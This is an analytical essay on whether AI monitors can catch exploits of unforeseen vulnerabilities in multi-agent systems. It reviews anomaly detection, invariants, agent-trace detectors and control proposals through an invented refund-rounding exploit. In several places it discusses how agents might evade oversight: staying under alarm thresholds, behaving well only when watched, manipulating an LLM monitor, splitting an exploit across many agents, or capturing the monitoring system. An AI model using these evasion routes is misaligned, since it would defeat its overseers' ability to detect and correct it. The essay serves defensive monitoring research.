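# Could an AI monitor watching many interacting agents detect exploits of unforeseen vulnerabilities?

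## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Security monitoring means reading a computer system's records to find misuse. The simplest method is to compare the records with descriptions of known attacks. This misses attacks on weaknesses that nobody has described because the system's builders do not know about them.

The problem has grown with the spread of software agents. An agent is a program, today often built on a language model, that takes actions in a shared system on someone's behalf. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Organisations already use agents to answer customers and write code, and agents from different organisations are beginning to interact. Agents act too quickly and too often for people to check every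 action, so some researchers propose using an AI to check them.

The full claim is that a capable AI that reads the action records of very many interacting agents can flag attempts to exploit weaknesses the system's designers never anticipated. The reasoning is that exploiting a weakness makes behaviour depart from ordinary use, and that this departure can be detected even when nobody knows what the weakness is.

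The monitor is the AI that reads the records and raises alarms. An unforeseen vulnerability is a weakness in a system's code, rules or incentives that its designers did not know about when they built the monitor. An exploit is the use of a vulnerability to gain something the designers did not intend the system to give. A vulnerability can be a software bug, but it can also be a badly drafted refund policy or a bonus scheme that pays agents for the wrong thing.

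### A marketplace with a rounding error

In an invented marketplace, 10,000 purchasing agents buy goods for their owners and claim refunds when something goes wrong. Each agent makes about 15 refund claims a day, with a standard deviation of 5, for a total of about 150,000. Nobody has noticed that the payment code rounds every refund up to the next cent. This hardly matters for honest agents, who pick up a stray fraction of a cent without seeking it, but an agent that files a great many tiny claims gains the fraction on each one.

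In case A, one agent makes 20,000 tiny claims a day. In case B, 1,000 agents make 20 each. No claim can gain more than a cent, so the marketplace loses at most $200 a day in either case. The records look quite different, though, because the agent in case A makes more than a thousand times the usual number of claims a day, while each agent in case B makes only as many as plenty of honest agents do on a busy day.

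Case B is a distributed exploit, which several agents divide among themselves so that no single record shows it. A per-agent monitor judges each agent's record on its own. A cross-agent monitor combines evidence from the records of several agents or accounts. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of agents that jointly scout a system, identifies a gap in existing research on much the same problem, which is how to detect a harmful collective from the system's boundary alone when its members can each stay within policy.

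A monitor can use signature detection, which flags behaviour that matches a description of a known attack. Anyone who knew of the rounding rule could quickly write a signature for its abuse, but they could also correct the rule. A monitor can also use anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a learned model of normal behaviour, or check invariants, which are statements that should stay true whatever the agents do, such as "refunds never exceed payments". The claim depends mostly on anomaly detection and invariants, because neither needs a description of the flaw.

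### Denning's hypothesis

The reasoning is much older than language models. James Anderson noted in a 1980 technical report that one could detect intruders by looking for departures from each user's established habits. Dorothy Denning developed this into a general model in "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987). Her working hypothesis was that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves using it abnormally, so security violations should appear as abnormal patterns in its audit records (the log of which user did what to which file or program). Her model would build a statistical profile of ordinary activity and report departures from it. Because this did not require knowing any particular vulnerability, people who hope to catch unforeseen exploits still reason as she did.

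Even if the hypothesis that "exploits involve abnormal use" is true, it supports detection only if the log records the abnormality and honest use seldom looks equally abnormal. The hypothesis also doesn't specify whose use has to be abnormal. Denning wrote about a single computer, and in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor objected that researchers had since applied her assumptions to whole networks almost unchanged. A marketplace of agents differs even more from a single computer. The "user" is now a program whose owner may replace it overnight, and in case B any abnormality would be a pattern across a thousand users.

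*Outside the Closed World* (2010) reports a "striking gap" between the amount of academic work on machine learning for intrusion detection and the number of real deployments, which were rare compared with those of other detection methods. It argues that the gap exists because finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks that machine learning does well. The paper predates language models by a decade, so it cannot settle what a present-day monitor could do, but it does show that a plausible hypothesis and two decades of research were not enough to produce working monitors.

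### The proposal in its present forms

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of the claim for modern agents. It assessed three ways to give regulators and companies information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers that tie an action to an agent, logs for later investigation, and automated real-time monitoring. The monitor would combine information from several agents, since one agent's conduct may be a problem only in combination with what others do. For example, vast numbers of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. The monitor would raise a flag when an indicator of collective activity passed a threshold. The paper's example of an indicator is correlation in price movements, which may be a sign of collusion between agents.

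They concede that a real-time monitor has to decide immediately, so it finds only the problems that it can identify immediately. They think it may suit clear rules best, such as usage caps and limits on an agent's permissions, although they allow for anomaly flags as well. Clear rules are poorly suited to exploits of unforeseen vulnerabilities, because nobody has yet written the rule that such an exploit breaks. For novel behaviour, they suggest analysing stored logs instead, and the findings could then improve the real-time monitor. They present all of this as options for further study and do not call for immediate adoption.

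Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind put forward the most ambitious version in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, before any single agent has it. They would confine such agents to a market with controlled connections to the outside world. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant ledger would record its transactions and decisions. AI tools would track interactions, transactions and flows of information in real time, because the volume may greatly exceed what human overseers can follow. Automatic "circuit breakers" would respond to signs such as a sudden jump in the frequency of transactions, with measures ranging from a higher fee for a few very active agents to a pause of all non-essential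 activity.

The case for monitoring in this design is that prevention alone will miss some failures, "particularly novel emergent behaviours or unanticipated collusion patterns". This comes close to the claim about unforeseen vulnerabilities. The concessions are correspondingly large:

- Agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so the criteria would have to be hidden and changing.
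- It may be possible for weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, but the safety of doing so needs more work as the stronger systems approach general intelligence.
- Central enforcement creates a prize. Whoever captured the monitoring infrastructure, whether people or the agents themselves, could disable it or turn it into a weapon.
- Many of the measures do not yet exist in developed form, and the design is meant for a future large-scale network of agents, not for the present one.

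In January 2026, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) made a narrower proposal in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They ask which of the methods that human institutions use against cartels would carry over to AI agents. One answer is an overseer agent, which observes the others, learns a detection model, and can limit an agent's rate of action or call in a human. It does not share in the market's ordinary rewards. Some overseers would check outcomes, such as prices and bids, for suspiciously stable patterns, and others would check the messages between agents. Alarms would trigger audits, and there would also be random audits to keep agents from behaving well only when they expect scrutiny. An auditor might replay an episode under changed conditions to test whether the agents still coordinate.

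Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental difficulty is telling coordination from correlation. Two agents with the same training data may act alike without coordinating. In a new kind of market, the overseer may also have no reliable picture of honest competition to compare the agents' behavior with. They also cite the resources needed to process so many records, the privacy and access limits that arise when different owners control the agents, and the likelihood that agents will adapt. Even a correct alarm may not show which agent, component or training choice was responsible.

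These are all design proposals, not reports of a working monitor. They mainly target collusion, concentrations of power and sudden gains in collective ability, which overlap only partly with exploits of unforeseen vulnerabilities. Agents may be able to collude without any flaw in the marketplace's code, and a single agent can abuse a rounding rule on its own. Success against cartels would therefore give the claim some support but would not prove it.

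### Five premises

Taken apart, the claim makes five assumptions:

1. An exploit leaves traces in the recorded actions.
2. The monitor sees those records.
3. The traces differ from honest behaviour in a way that the monitor can recognise without a description of the flaw.
4. The monitor does so with few enough false alarms.
5. It does so in time, and nobody has deceived or compromised it.

The claim needs all of them at once, and a little arithmetic shows how much that demands. Let *t* be the share of exploits that leave a trace in the records. Of those, let *a* be the share whose traces reach the monitor. Of those in turn, let *r* be the share that the monitor is able to recognise, and *s* the share of recognisable cases in which it raises the alarm soon enough and without anyone having misled it. The share of exploits that it catches in time is then

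*t* × *a* × *r* × *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each share is 90 per cent. The monitor then catches 0.9⁴ of the exploits, or about 66 per cent. A monitor that recognised every trace it received, so that *r* was 1, would still catch only about 73 per cent. With *t* and *a* at 90 per cent, no monitor can catch more than 81 per cent, because the other exploits never appear in anything it reads.

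Premise 4 determines how high *r* can go, although it is not a factor in the product. Recall is the share of real exploits that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real exploits, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are exploits. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so the useful measure is its recall when the alarms are few enough for somebody to investigate.

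### What a more capable monitor changes

Proposals of this kind draw much of their appeal from the rapid improvement of AI. Improvement helps unevenly across the premises.

Making the monitor more intelligent helps least with premise 1, the existence of a trace, because people decide what a system will record before they know where its flaws are. Idowu and colleagues write, "Monitoring is only as strong as the logs it can see." They would have platforms record messages between agents, actions such as bids and calls to outside software, and what agents read from and write to memory. But fuller logs cost money, and Chan and colleagues note that a log may include only actions above some level of significance. A marketplace that logged only refunds above one dollar would have no record of the rounding exploit in either case, and a more intelligent monitor could not recover the missing data later.

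Premise 2, access to the records, depends mostly on law and organisation. The company that runs an agent can by default see everything the agent receives and produces, while the provider of an outside service sees only the requests it receives. A customer may have a contract under which the company keeps no logs, and data protection law may treat the logs as personal data. Some users run agents on their own machines, and Chan and colleagues point out that a malicious user could do so to avoid being monitored. In Case B, it would also help a great deal to know whether the thousand agents belong to one owner. The US commodities regulator, the CFTC, provides a precedent by collecting identifying information on large traders so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

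Who could hold such a combined record depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments in which agents use public infrastructure with no central authority. The operator of the invented marketplace could hold the record because every refund claim passes through its own software. On the open internet there may be no such operator. Tomašev and colleagues assume a walled market with a common ledger, so premise 2 is true by assumption inside that market but remains an open question elsewhere.

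The monitor's capability should matter most for premise 3. A simple statistical monitor compares counts and amounts. A monitor built on a strong language model might also read the marketplace's refund policy, consider what a buyer could want from thousands of tiny claims, and work out the rounding rule by itself. Denning's model could only notice that something had changed. Even a strong monitor can't recognise an exploit if the exploiting agents' records look just like honest ones in every respect that the log covers. Changes in normal behaviour are also a problem. According to *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), agents drift naturally as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless. A better monitor can keep updating its baseline, but it may then come to treat a slow exploit as normal.

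Better judgement should help a more capable monitor somewhat with premise 4, which concerns false alarms. The monitor can investigate an odd case before raising an alarm, and might find that a bad batch of goods explains a burst of refunds. But it cannot change the base rate of exploits. If they are very rare, even a small false positive rate across 150,000 claims a day may fill the alarm queue with honest claims.

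Premise 5 is the only one that greater capability could weaken as well as strengthen. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, an article that applies the law and economics of agency to AI, calls using AI agents to monitor other agents "promising—though potentially perilous". Unlike people, such monitors might keep up with the speed and scale of the agents they watch, but they are open to the same failures as those agents. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model can share vulnerabilities, and there is no obvious reason a monitor built on that model would be exempt. A monitor that reads free text is also exposed to manipulation, because the watched agents write some of that text. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar worry that the AI judges in their market would need protection against manipulation. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 bear on how serious these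 worries are.

Premise 5 depends on how capable the monitor is relative to the agents it watches, and a general advance in AI improves both. A marketplace might have to run its best model as the monitor on every claim to stay ahead of customers who use the same model only when it pays them. Cost favours a cheaper monitor that screens everything and passes on a few cases for closer study, but its recall then limits the recall of the whole system.

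Timeliness also depends on what happens after the alarm. Kolt observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them, and that if an AI monitor leads people to trust agents more, its failures could do lasting and widespread damage. In the marketplace, somebody still has to hold the payments, find the rounding rule and correct it. In case A, an alarm on the first day would save nearly all the money, but after a year as much as $73,000 would already be gone.

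## How can a monitor flag an attack that nobody has described?

Signature detection cannot flag an attack that exploits an unknown vulnerability, because nobody can write a signature for it in advance. A faster or more intelligent matching program would not change this.

Signatures can still help indirectly, because an attacker who gets in through an unknown flaw may then do something familiar. Google's threat detection for AI agents looks for connections to known bad IP addresses and for reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on a compromised machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also describes analyzing scripts for malicious code. In the invented marketplace, the agent only files its claims and collects the money, so there is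 no familiar second step to detect. To catch that, a monitor has to compare the record with something other than past attacks.

### Statistical anomaly detection

A statistical monitor starts from records of ordinary use. The operator fits a model of normal behaviour to them, the monitor scores each new case by its distance from the model, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. For a single measure, such as refund claims per day, the model can be just a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. An agent that makes *x* claims then scores

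*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

which is the number of standard deviations between its count and the mean.

In case A, where one agent makes 20,000 claims, the score is (20,000 − 15) / 5 = 3,997. Any sensible threshold catches this, even if the monitor doesn't know what the agent gains. In case B, each agent makes 20 claims and scores (20 − 15) / 5 = 1. If honest counts follow a bell curve, about one honest agent in six scores at least that high on any day. The common threshold of 3 misses all thousand exploiting agents.

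Measuring claim size as well as claim count might help. Suppose that an honest agent's average claim is $40, with a standard deviation of $10 across agents, and that an exploiting agent's average claim in case B is 10 cents. Each exploiting agent is about 4 standard deviations below the mean in claim size. If claim size and claim count are independent, the combined distance is √(1² + 3.99²), or about 4.1, and the monitor flags every exploiting agent.

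But somebody had to decide to measure claim size. That choice is obvious to anyone who knows about the rounding rule, but otherwise claim size is just one of hundreds of things that a marketplace could measure, and each extra measure adds another chance of flagging an honest agent. A neural network can combine many measures by learning to reconstruct normal records. Its error in reconstructing a new record then serves as the score for how unusual that record is. This method can detect unusual combinations that nobody thought to look for, but only in the data that the log contains.

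Statistical methods therefore suit exploits that are profitable only when an agent repeats them very often, acts unusually fast, or transfers unusual sums. They are poor at catching a single ordinary-sized refund that the marketplace should not have paid.

### Models of sequences

Counting ignores the order of events. In "A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built a detector that used only order. They recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) that several programs made. From normal runs, they stored which calls followed which within a short window. They then scored each new run by how many of its pairs of calls were missing from the stored data. Intrusions against the mail program sendmail produced mismatches, although the stored data included nothing about intrusions. The method could not catch an attack in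 which the program behaved normally, such as a login with a stolen password.

An agent's tool calls form a similar sequence. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from the logs of a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. The detector does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which an operator often cannot get.

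TraceAegis uses normal runs to sort the tools into levels. A tool may lead only to tools one level down, while tools on the same level can run in any order. It then cuts long runs into short units. For example, a run in which a clinic's agent sends a patient to two departments becomes two units. Next, a language model turns the units into rules about their content. If a patient with knee pain and a patient with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule is that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if the order of its calls does not fit the levels or its content breaks a rule.

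By design, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them, so an abnormal sequence that gets into the training data may count as normal from then on.

The tests used two simulated agents, one directing patients to clinic departments and the other routing purchasing requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs contained a sequence that was new to the profile, for example because a tool's response included malicious instructions. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. Five language models judged the runs without TraceAegis as a baseline, and then TraceAegis was tested using the same models. The table gives recall in per cent.

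| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 76.0 | 93.3 | 34.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 58.3 | 94.0 | 39.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8 | 96.7 | 75.3 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 93.3 |

Recall rose in all ten comparisons, although precision fell for four of the five models in the purchasing task. Much of the gain in recall came from the levels. When the researchers removed them, recall with GPT-OSS-120B in the clinic task fell from 97 to 58 per cent, and rules for different departments became mixed together.

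The published scores are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the normal clinic runs and 7 per cent of the normal purchasing runs. Real exploits are far rarer than in such a test set, so at the same error rates a larger share of flags would be false alarms, even though these rates are small compared with the recall.

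Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried their detector, TraceAegis, on a technology company's own agent, which searches code for vulnerabilities. The company's testers injected 140 anomalies into the order or content of the agent's steps, and TraceAegis found 132 of them (94 per cent). The paper gives no false positive rate for this exercise.

The researchers built the detector's profile from normal runs only, so the detector had never seen the anomalies it caught. This makes the results better evidence about unforeseen exploits than a test on attacks from the training data would be. But the researchers designed the detector to check sequence and content, and then built the benchmark's anomalies to disrupt one or the other. Nobody has shown how it would perform against an exploit that someone else found in a system whose flaws the testers didn't know.

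Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took a different route and trained a small language model on labelled examples of failure. They started with successful runs from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web browsing. They then inserted a fault into a copy of each run and had another language model write a plausible continuation. The result was 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. There were three types of fault:

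- failing the task through bad reasoning or a wrong action
- taking redundant steps, such as going round in a loop
- carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished

The detector had to give a verdict and name the first faulty step, so that the agent could return to that step and try again. On unseen test runs, its recall was 82.5 per cent, against 69.0 per cent for the same 4-billion-parameter model before the extra training. The gap was much larger for locating the fault: TrajAD named the right step and correctly described the error in 53.8 per cent of cases, while none of the models without the extra training reached 10 per cent.

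This is good evidence that training helps a monitor find known types of fault. It is weak evidence about unforeseen exploits, because the same three types appear in both the training and test data, and all of them are an agent's own mistakes, not attacks. In one experiment, the researchers left all tasks in simulated physical surroundings out of training. The detector scored almost as well on those tasks as a version trained on them (83.1 against 83.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall). Its training therefore carried over to a new setting, but the faults were still of the same three types.

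Neither detector is clearly suited to the rounding exploit. Each claim follows the usual order of calls and has valid content, so TraceAegis would probably pass all 20,000 claims in case A, although a simple count would catch the exploit immediately. TrajAD might flag the repetition as wasteful, since redundant steps are among the faults it was trained on, but an agent can be wasteful for innocent reasons. Sequence models should do better with flaws that can be exploited only by taking steps in an unusual order, such as cancelling a purchase while a refund is under way.

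### Models of interaction graphs

When several agents share a task, a graph can record who passed what to whom, which a single sequence leaves out. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent and tool as a node, and each message or tool call as an edge with a time and content. One graph, drawn before the system runs, shows the interactions that its design allows. While the system runs, the monitor draws a second graph of what actually happens.

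The monitor then uses existing safety models to check the graph's nodes and edges. It checks whether each node behaves as its role requires, for example whether an agent uses only the tools it should, and whether each edge shows signs of manipulation, such as a message that changes another agent's task without authority. It also compares whole paths through the graph with a library of suspicious paths, because a chain of steps can do harm even if each step looks harmless. When a path matches, the monitor rechecks its nodes and edges with a stricter threshold, and if it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

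The library of attack paths shows how easily a detector of unknown attacks can become a detector of anticipated ones. He and colleagues decided against treating every unexpected path as a possible attack because that would raise too many false alarms. Instead, they have a language model work out likely attack paths from the agents' tools and permissions, and security experts then correct the list. Unlike ordinary signatures, the list can cover attacks that have never happened, but a person or model still has to think of each path in advance. The checks on nodes and edges would have to catch any exploit that nobody anticipated.

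The evidence comes from two case studies, one of an email assistant and one of Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system. The monitor detected the attacks that the researchers staged in both. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same routes through the graph as legitimate emails, so the monitor had to rely on the content of the messages and tool calls. The paper has no detection rates, false alarm rates or baselines, so it shows that such a monitor can be built but not how well it works. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor, although the researchers acknowledge that its language model can be manipulated.

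A graph helps with case B only if something in it links the thousand agents. They don't need to message each other, and each deals with the marketplace as an honest agent does. A shared owner or bank account would connect them in the graph, if the monitor could see it.

### Invariants

To check an invariant, the monitor tests the operator's statement against the records and scores it true or false. This requires no model of normal behaviour. The invariant "Refunds never exceed payments" can catch the rounding exploit in both cases, even though it doesn't mention rounding, because it covers every way of getting back more than one paid.

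Suppose an agent buys 100 washers for $1.01 and returns them one at a time. Each washer cost 1.01 cents, but the payment code rounds the refund up to 2 cents. A check that no item's refund exceeds the price paid for it fails on the first claim. The result is the same whether one agent files 20,000 claims or a thousand agents file 20 each.

How soon the check catches the exploit, if at all, depends on its details. If it compares totals for whole orders, it raises no alarm until the refunds pass $1.01, at the 51st washer. An agent in case A reaches that point within minutes or hours, and an agent in case B, at 20 claims a day, reaches it on the third day. An agent that returned only 50 washers from each order would never set off the alarm. An engineer might also allow a one-cent tolerance to stop complaints about harmless rounding differences, and the item check would then miss this exploit.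 The check also has to take the price from the purchase record, because it would miss the error if it used a figure that the faulty payment code had already rounded.

Honest agents would also set off the alarm whenever their refund included a fraction of a cent. This is an advantage when the flaw is unforeseen, because the operator may learn of the rounding rule before anyone exploits it. But the alarm does not distinguish agents that abuse the rule from those that benefit by accident, so the operator needs other evidence before penalising anyone.

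Google has published a refund agent with similar checks. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration where a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. A separate gateway enforces transaction limits by fixed rules and can block the refund before it happens. Google's design does not rely on telling the agent to keep refunds below the order's value, because a manipulative request can get round that instruction. The agent also signs each change it makes to the refund database. If somebody later alters the amount, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert.

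The example shows that invariants don't depend on a language model's judgement and that an operator can often enforce them in advance instead of waiting for an alarm. However, a $10,000 refund on a $149 order is a crude violation, and Google chose it for a demonstration. A limit on transaction size would not stop refunds that are less than a cent too high.

A monitor that checks invariants misses any exploit that violates none of them. For example, an agent that claims a refund for goods that arrived intact gets back exactly what it paid. To catch it, the operator needs another invariant, such as "every refund corresponds to a returned or faulty item", and records to check it against. Agents that collude on prices may break no rule about payments. Writing invariants therefore still takes foresight, but it is easier than predicting attacks because the operator only has to know what the system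 must protect. The method works best for things a computer can add up, such as money and stock, and worst for standards that are hard to put into a formula, such as fair dealing.

### A language model that looks for a purpose

The last method is to give a language model the agent's actions, a description of its job and the rules of the system, and have it judge what the agent is trying to do. The model returns a verdict with reasons, and sometimes a score. Google Cloud, for example, gives each agent session a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a true anomaly.

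A little probability shows why this could go beyond statistics. The operator wants to know the odds that a record comes from an exploit, and by Bayes' rule these are

P(exploit | record) / P(honest | record) = [P(record | exploit) / P(record | honest)] × [P(exploit) / P(honest)].

An anomaly detector estimates only P(record | honest), the chance that honest use would produce such a record. It can't estimate P(record | exploit), because it has no model of exploits. Two records can be equally rare among honest agents and still deserve very different treatment. An agent that returns 300 blankets in one day may have received a wet delivery, but 20 washers returned in 20 separate claims, when one claim would do, are harder to explain innocently. A language model's training data includes many accounts of how people cheat refund schemes and loyalty programmes, so it might be able to make a rough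 estimate of P(record | exploit) even for a scheme that isn't in that data.

If so, it could catch case B from one agent's record, even though that agent's claim count is only one standard deviation above the mean. It could also show the operator what to look for in the payment code, which a score of 4.1 does not.

The monitor first needs a log with enough detail. If the log records only the number of claims and not the items or the orders, no reader can see the strange way of returning washers. The model also needs information about what is normal in this particular business. In the TraceAegis tests, on runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, GPT-OSS-120B on its own caught 120 of 150 in the clinic and only 13 of 150 in the purchasing system. The other four models also did worse in purchasing. This is probably because general knowledge is enough to see that back pain is not a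 matter for psychiatry, whereas each company decides for itself which division should handle a purchasing request. With the profile of normal runs, GPT-OSS-120B caught 149 in the clinic and 130 in purchasing.

The rounding exploit falls between these examples. General knowledge is enough to identify the claims as suspicious, but a confident judgment would also require information about whether the marketplace's software makes honest agents file a separate claim for every item.

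It is unclear how capable the model must be. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger general-purpose models do not solve the problem, since a model with 8 billion parameters did no better overall than one with 4 billion. But both are very small by current standards, so the comparison can't support a conclusion about frontier models. Some of the five models in the TraceAegis tests are much larger, but all five date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what a monitor built on a leading model of late 2026 could do. The scores are still a reason to doubt that such a monitor could do without local knowledge, because a company's private conventions do not appear in any model's training data.

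A language model also takes far longer than a formula to judge a record and, unlike a formula, may give different answers about the same record on different days.

### Layers

Because the methods differ so much in cost, practical designs combine them. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a current example. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses the logs and traces of an agent's sessions in three layers:

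1. Fast statistical and machine-learning models go through the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A reasoning step examines the sessions that the first layer flagged, and gives a verdict and an explanation in ordinary language.
3. A closer analysis looks at individual tool calls, with their parameters and their history in the conversation.

The service looks for five kinds of trouble: misuse of tools, abuse of identity or privileges, failures that spread from one agent to another, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of resources. These are broad categories of behaviour, so an exploit can fall into one of them even if nobody knows the flaw behind it. Because the analysis runs alongside the agents, it does not slow them down, but the service reports a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. The gateway in Google's refund demonstration can block such an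 action.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives an example of the layers working together. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its stock-listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The calls cause no error and break no explicit policy. The first layer flags the unusual number of calls, and the language model in the second then interprets the session as scraping, the bulk copying of data. Neither layer needs a signature for this attack.

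The inventory agent resembles case A, however, because its high volume makes it detectable. In case B, each agent's claim count would be only one standard deviation from the mean, so a first layer that counted claims would pass nothing on. The language model might well have interpreted the evidence about the washers correctly, but it would never receive it. The first layer's recall therefore limits the whole system's recall, and Google's overview does not give a recall or a false positive rate for any layer.

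The service is also limited to agents that run on Google's platform, were built with its toolkit and log their prompts and responses, and the customer has to switch it on. A company could use it to watch its own agents, but the operator of the marketplace could not use it to watch customers' agents that run elsewhere. Google introduced the service as a private preview, for which customers must request access, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list no wider release up to 23 November 2026.

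Pogorelec reports that Google is also working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business, using ordinary language and fixed rules, and to test these definitions on past traffic. A company could then add its own invariants and local conventions, which a general-purpose model lacks.

A layered design depends less on its first layer if it also sends some sessions to the language model at random. Suppose the marketplace sends the records of 1 per cent of its agents each day, whatever their scores. In case A, the sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including the one exploiting agent, but the count has already caught that agent. In case B, the sample includes about 10 of the thousand exploiting agents on an average day. Even if the language model recognises the exploit in only one record out of ten, the chance that it does so at least once on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,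 or about 63 per cent. Over three days the chance rises to about 95 per cent, provided that the daily samples are independent and the model's errors are too. The second condition is doubtful, because a model that fails to recognise the exploit in one agent's record may well fail with a thousand similar records.

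## Can an exploit be told apart from honest novelty?

Most of these methods flag unfamiliar behaviour, which only partly overlaps with the exploits the operator wants to find. An exploit may look normal, as in case B, where the claim counts are modest. Honest behaviour may also look unfamiliar. Suppose a courier starts to require a separate label for every returned item, and an agent buying for a chain of hardware shops then files 5,000 small claims overnight. On most measures, its record would resemble the one in case A.

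*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a real case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. The price needed correcting, and an anomaly detector would have flagged it at once, but neither program was exploiting anything.

### Overlap between honest and exploiting records

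Let *P* be the distribution of honest records and *Q* the distribution of records from some exploit. An alarm rule amounts to a list of the records that set it off. Its recall is the share of *Q* on that list, and its false positive rate is the share of *P* on it. Statisticians call the largest gap any rule can achieve between these two rates the total variation distance. It depends only on *P* and *Q*, and is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no records in common.

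In case B, suppose that daily claim counts average 20 for exploiting agents and 15 for honest ones, both with a standard deviation of 5. If the count is the only evidence, flagging every agent with more than 17.5 claims catches 69 per cent of the exploiting agents and flags 31 per cent of the honest ones. No other rule gives a difference larger than these 38 points. A threshold of 30 claims flags only about 0.1 per cent of honest agents, but it catches only about 2 per cent of the exploiting ones. A more intelligent monitor does no better unless it finds other evidence, such as the size of the claims.

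Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that if an exploit sometimes produces records that honest use can also produce, every test makes some errors, even if the operator knows the honest distribution exactly. If the exploit never produces such records, knowing the honest distribution exactly is enough for perfect detection, because every exploiting record has zero probability under that distribution.

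A $10,000 refund on a $149 order is easy to identify as an exploit, since honest use of a working system never produces one. A claim for one returned washer is harder to judge because an honest agent could file the same claim. Exploiting agents use the same tools as honest agents, so their actions probably often look alike in the logs. The operator can sometimes make them easier to distinguish by recording more, such as the order that each claim belongs to.

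### Every score has blind spots

With an unforeseen vulnerability, the operator doesn't know *Q* at all. Zhang and colleagues treat this case as a test on a single record. The monitor has to decide whether the record came from *P* or from some other distribution, about which it assumes nothing. It computes a score from the record, and may use perfect knowledge of *P*. The main condition is that the score discards some information, so that different records can have the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there are always other distributions against which the test does no better than chance, meaning that its recall equals its false positive rate.

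The proof constructs such a distribution by moving probability between records that have the same score. Suppose honest refund amounts end in each value from .00 to .99 equally often, and the monitor scores each ending by how rare it is. Every ending then gets the same score. If an exploit works only on amounts that end in .37, the exploiting claims get the same score as honest ones, and no threshold separates them.

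The example also shows that, despite the theorem, one score can easily detect an exploit that another misses. A monitor that looked at 20 of an agent's claims together would see that all of them ended in .37. If honest endings are independent, the chance that 20 honest claims all share the same ending is 1 in 10³⁸. But the theorem still applies to the longer record. If the monitor condenses a whole day's log into a score, some other distribution of logs will defeat that score in the same way.

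If an exploit's records differ in distribution from honest ones, some rule can detect it better than chance, but no single score works against all such exploits. The operator therefore has to choose which differences to look for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detection task makes no sense until someone specifies which unfamiliar distributions matter.

If the operator can guess *Q*, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best score is the ratio of the record's probability under *Q* to its probability under *P*. A language-model judge would also be estimating this ratio. A perfect model of honest behaviour can therefore do worse than a faulty one, if the faults happen to push its scores towards the ratio.

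Real detectors have failed badly even when the unfamiliar data looked obviously different. Image models trained on photographs of clothing gave higher probabilities to pictures of handwritten digits than to clothing, so a rule that flagged improbable images did worse than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' estimates, not to any real overlap between digits and clothes. Better models could correct such errors, so progress in AI should help a monitor in this respect.

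### "Rare" depends on how the log measures behaviour

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that better estimates would not be enough for monitors that flag records with a low probability density. For a continuous quantity such as time, density is probability per unit of the recorded quantity, so recording the same fact differently changes it.

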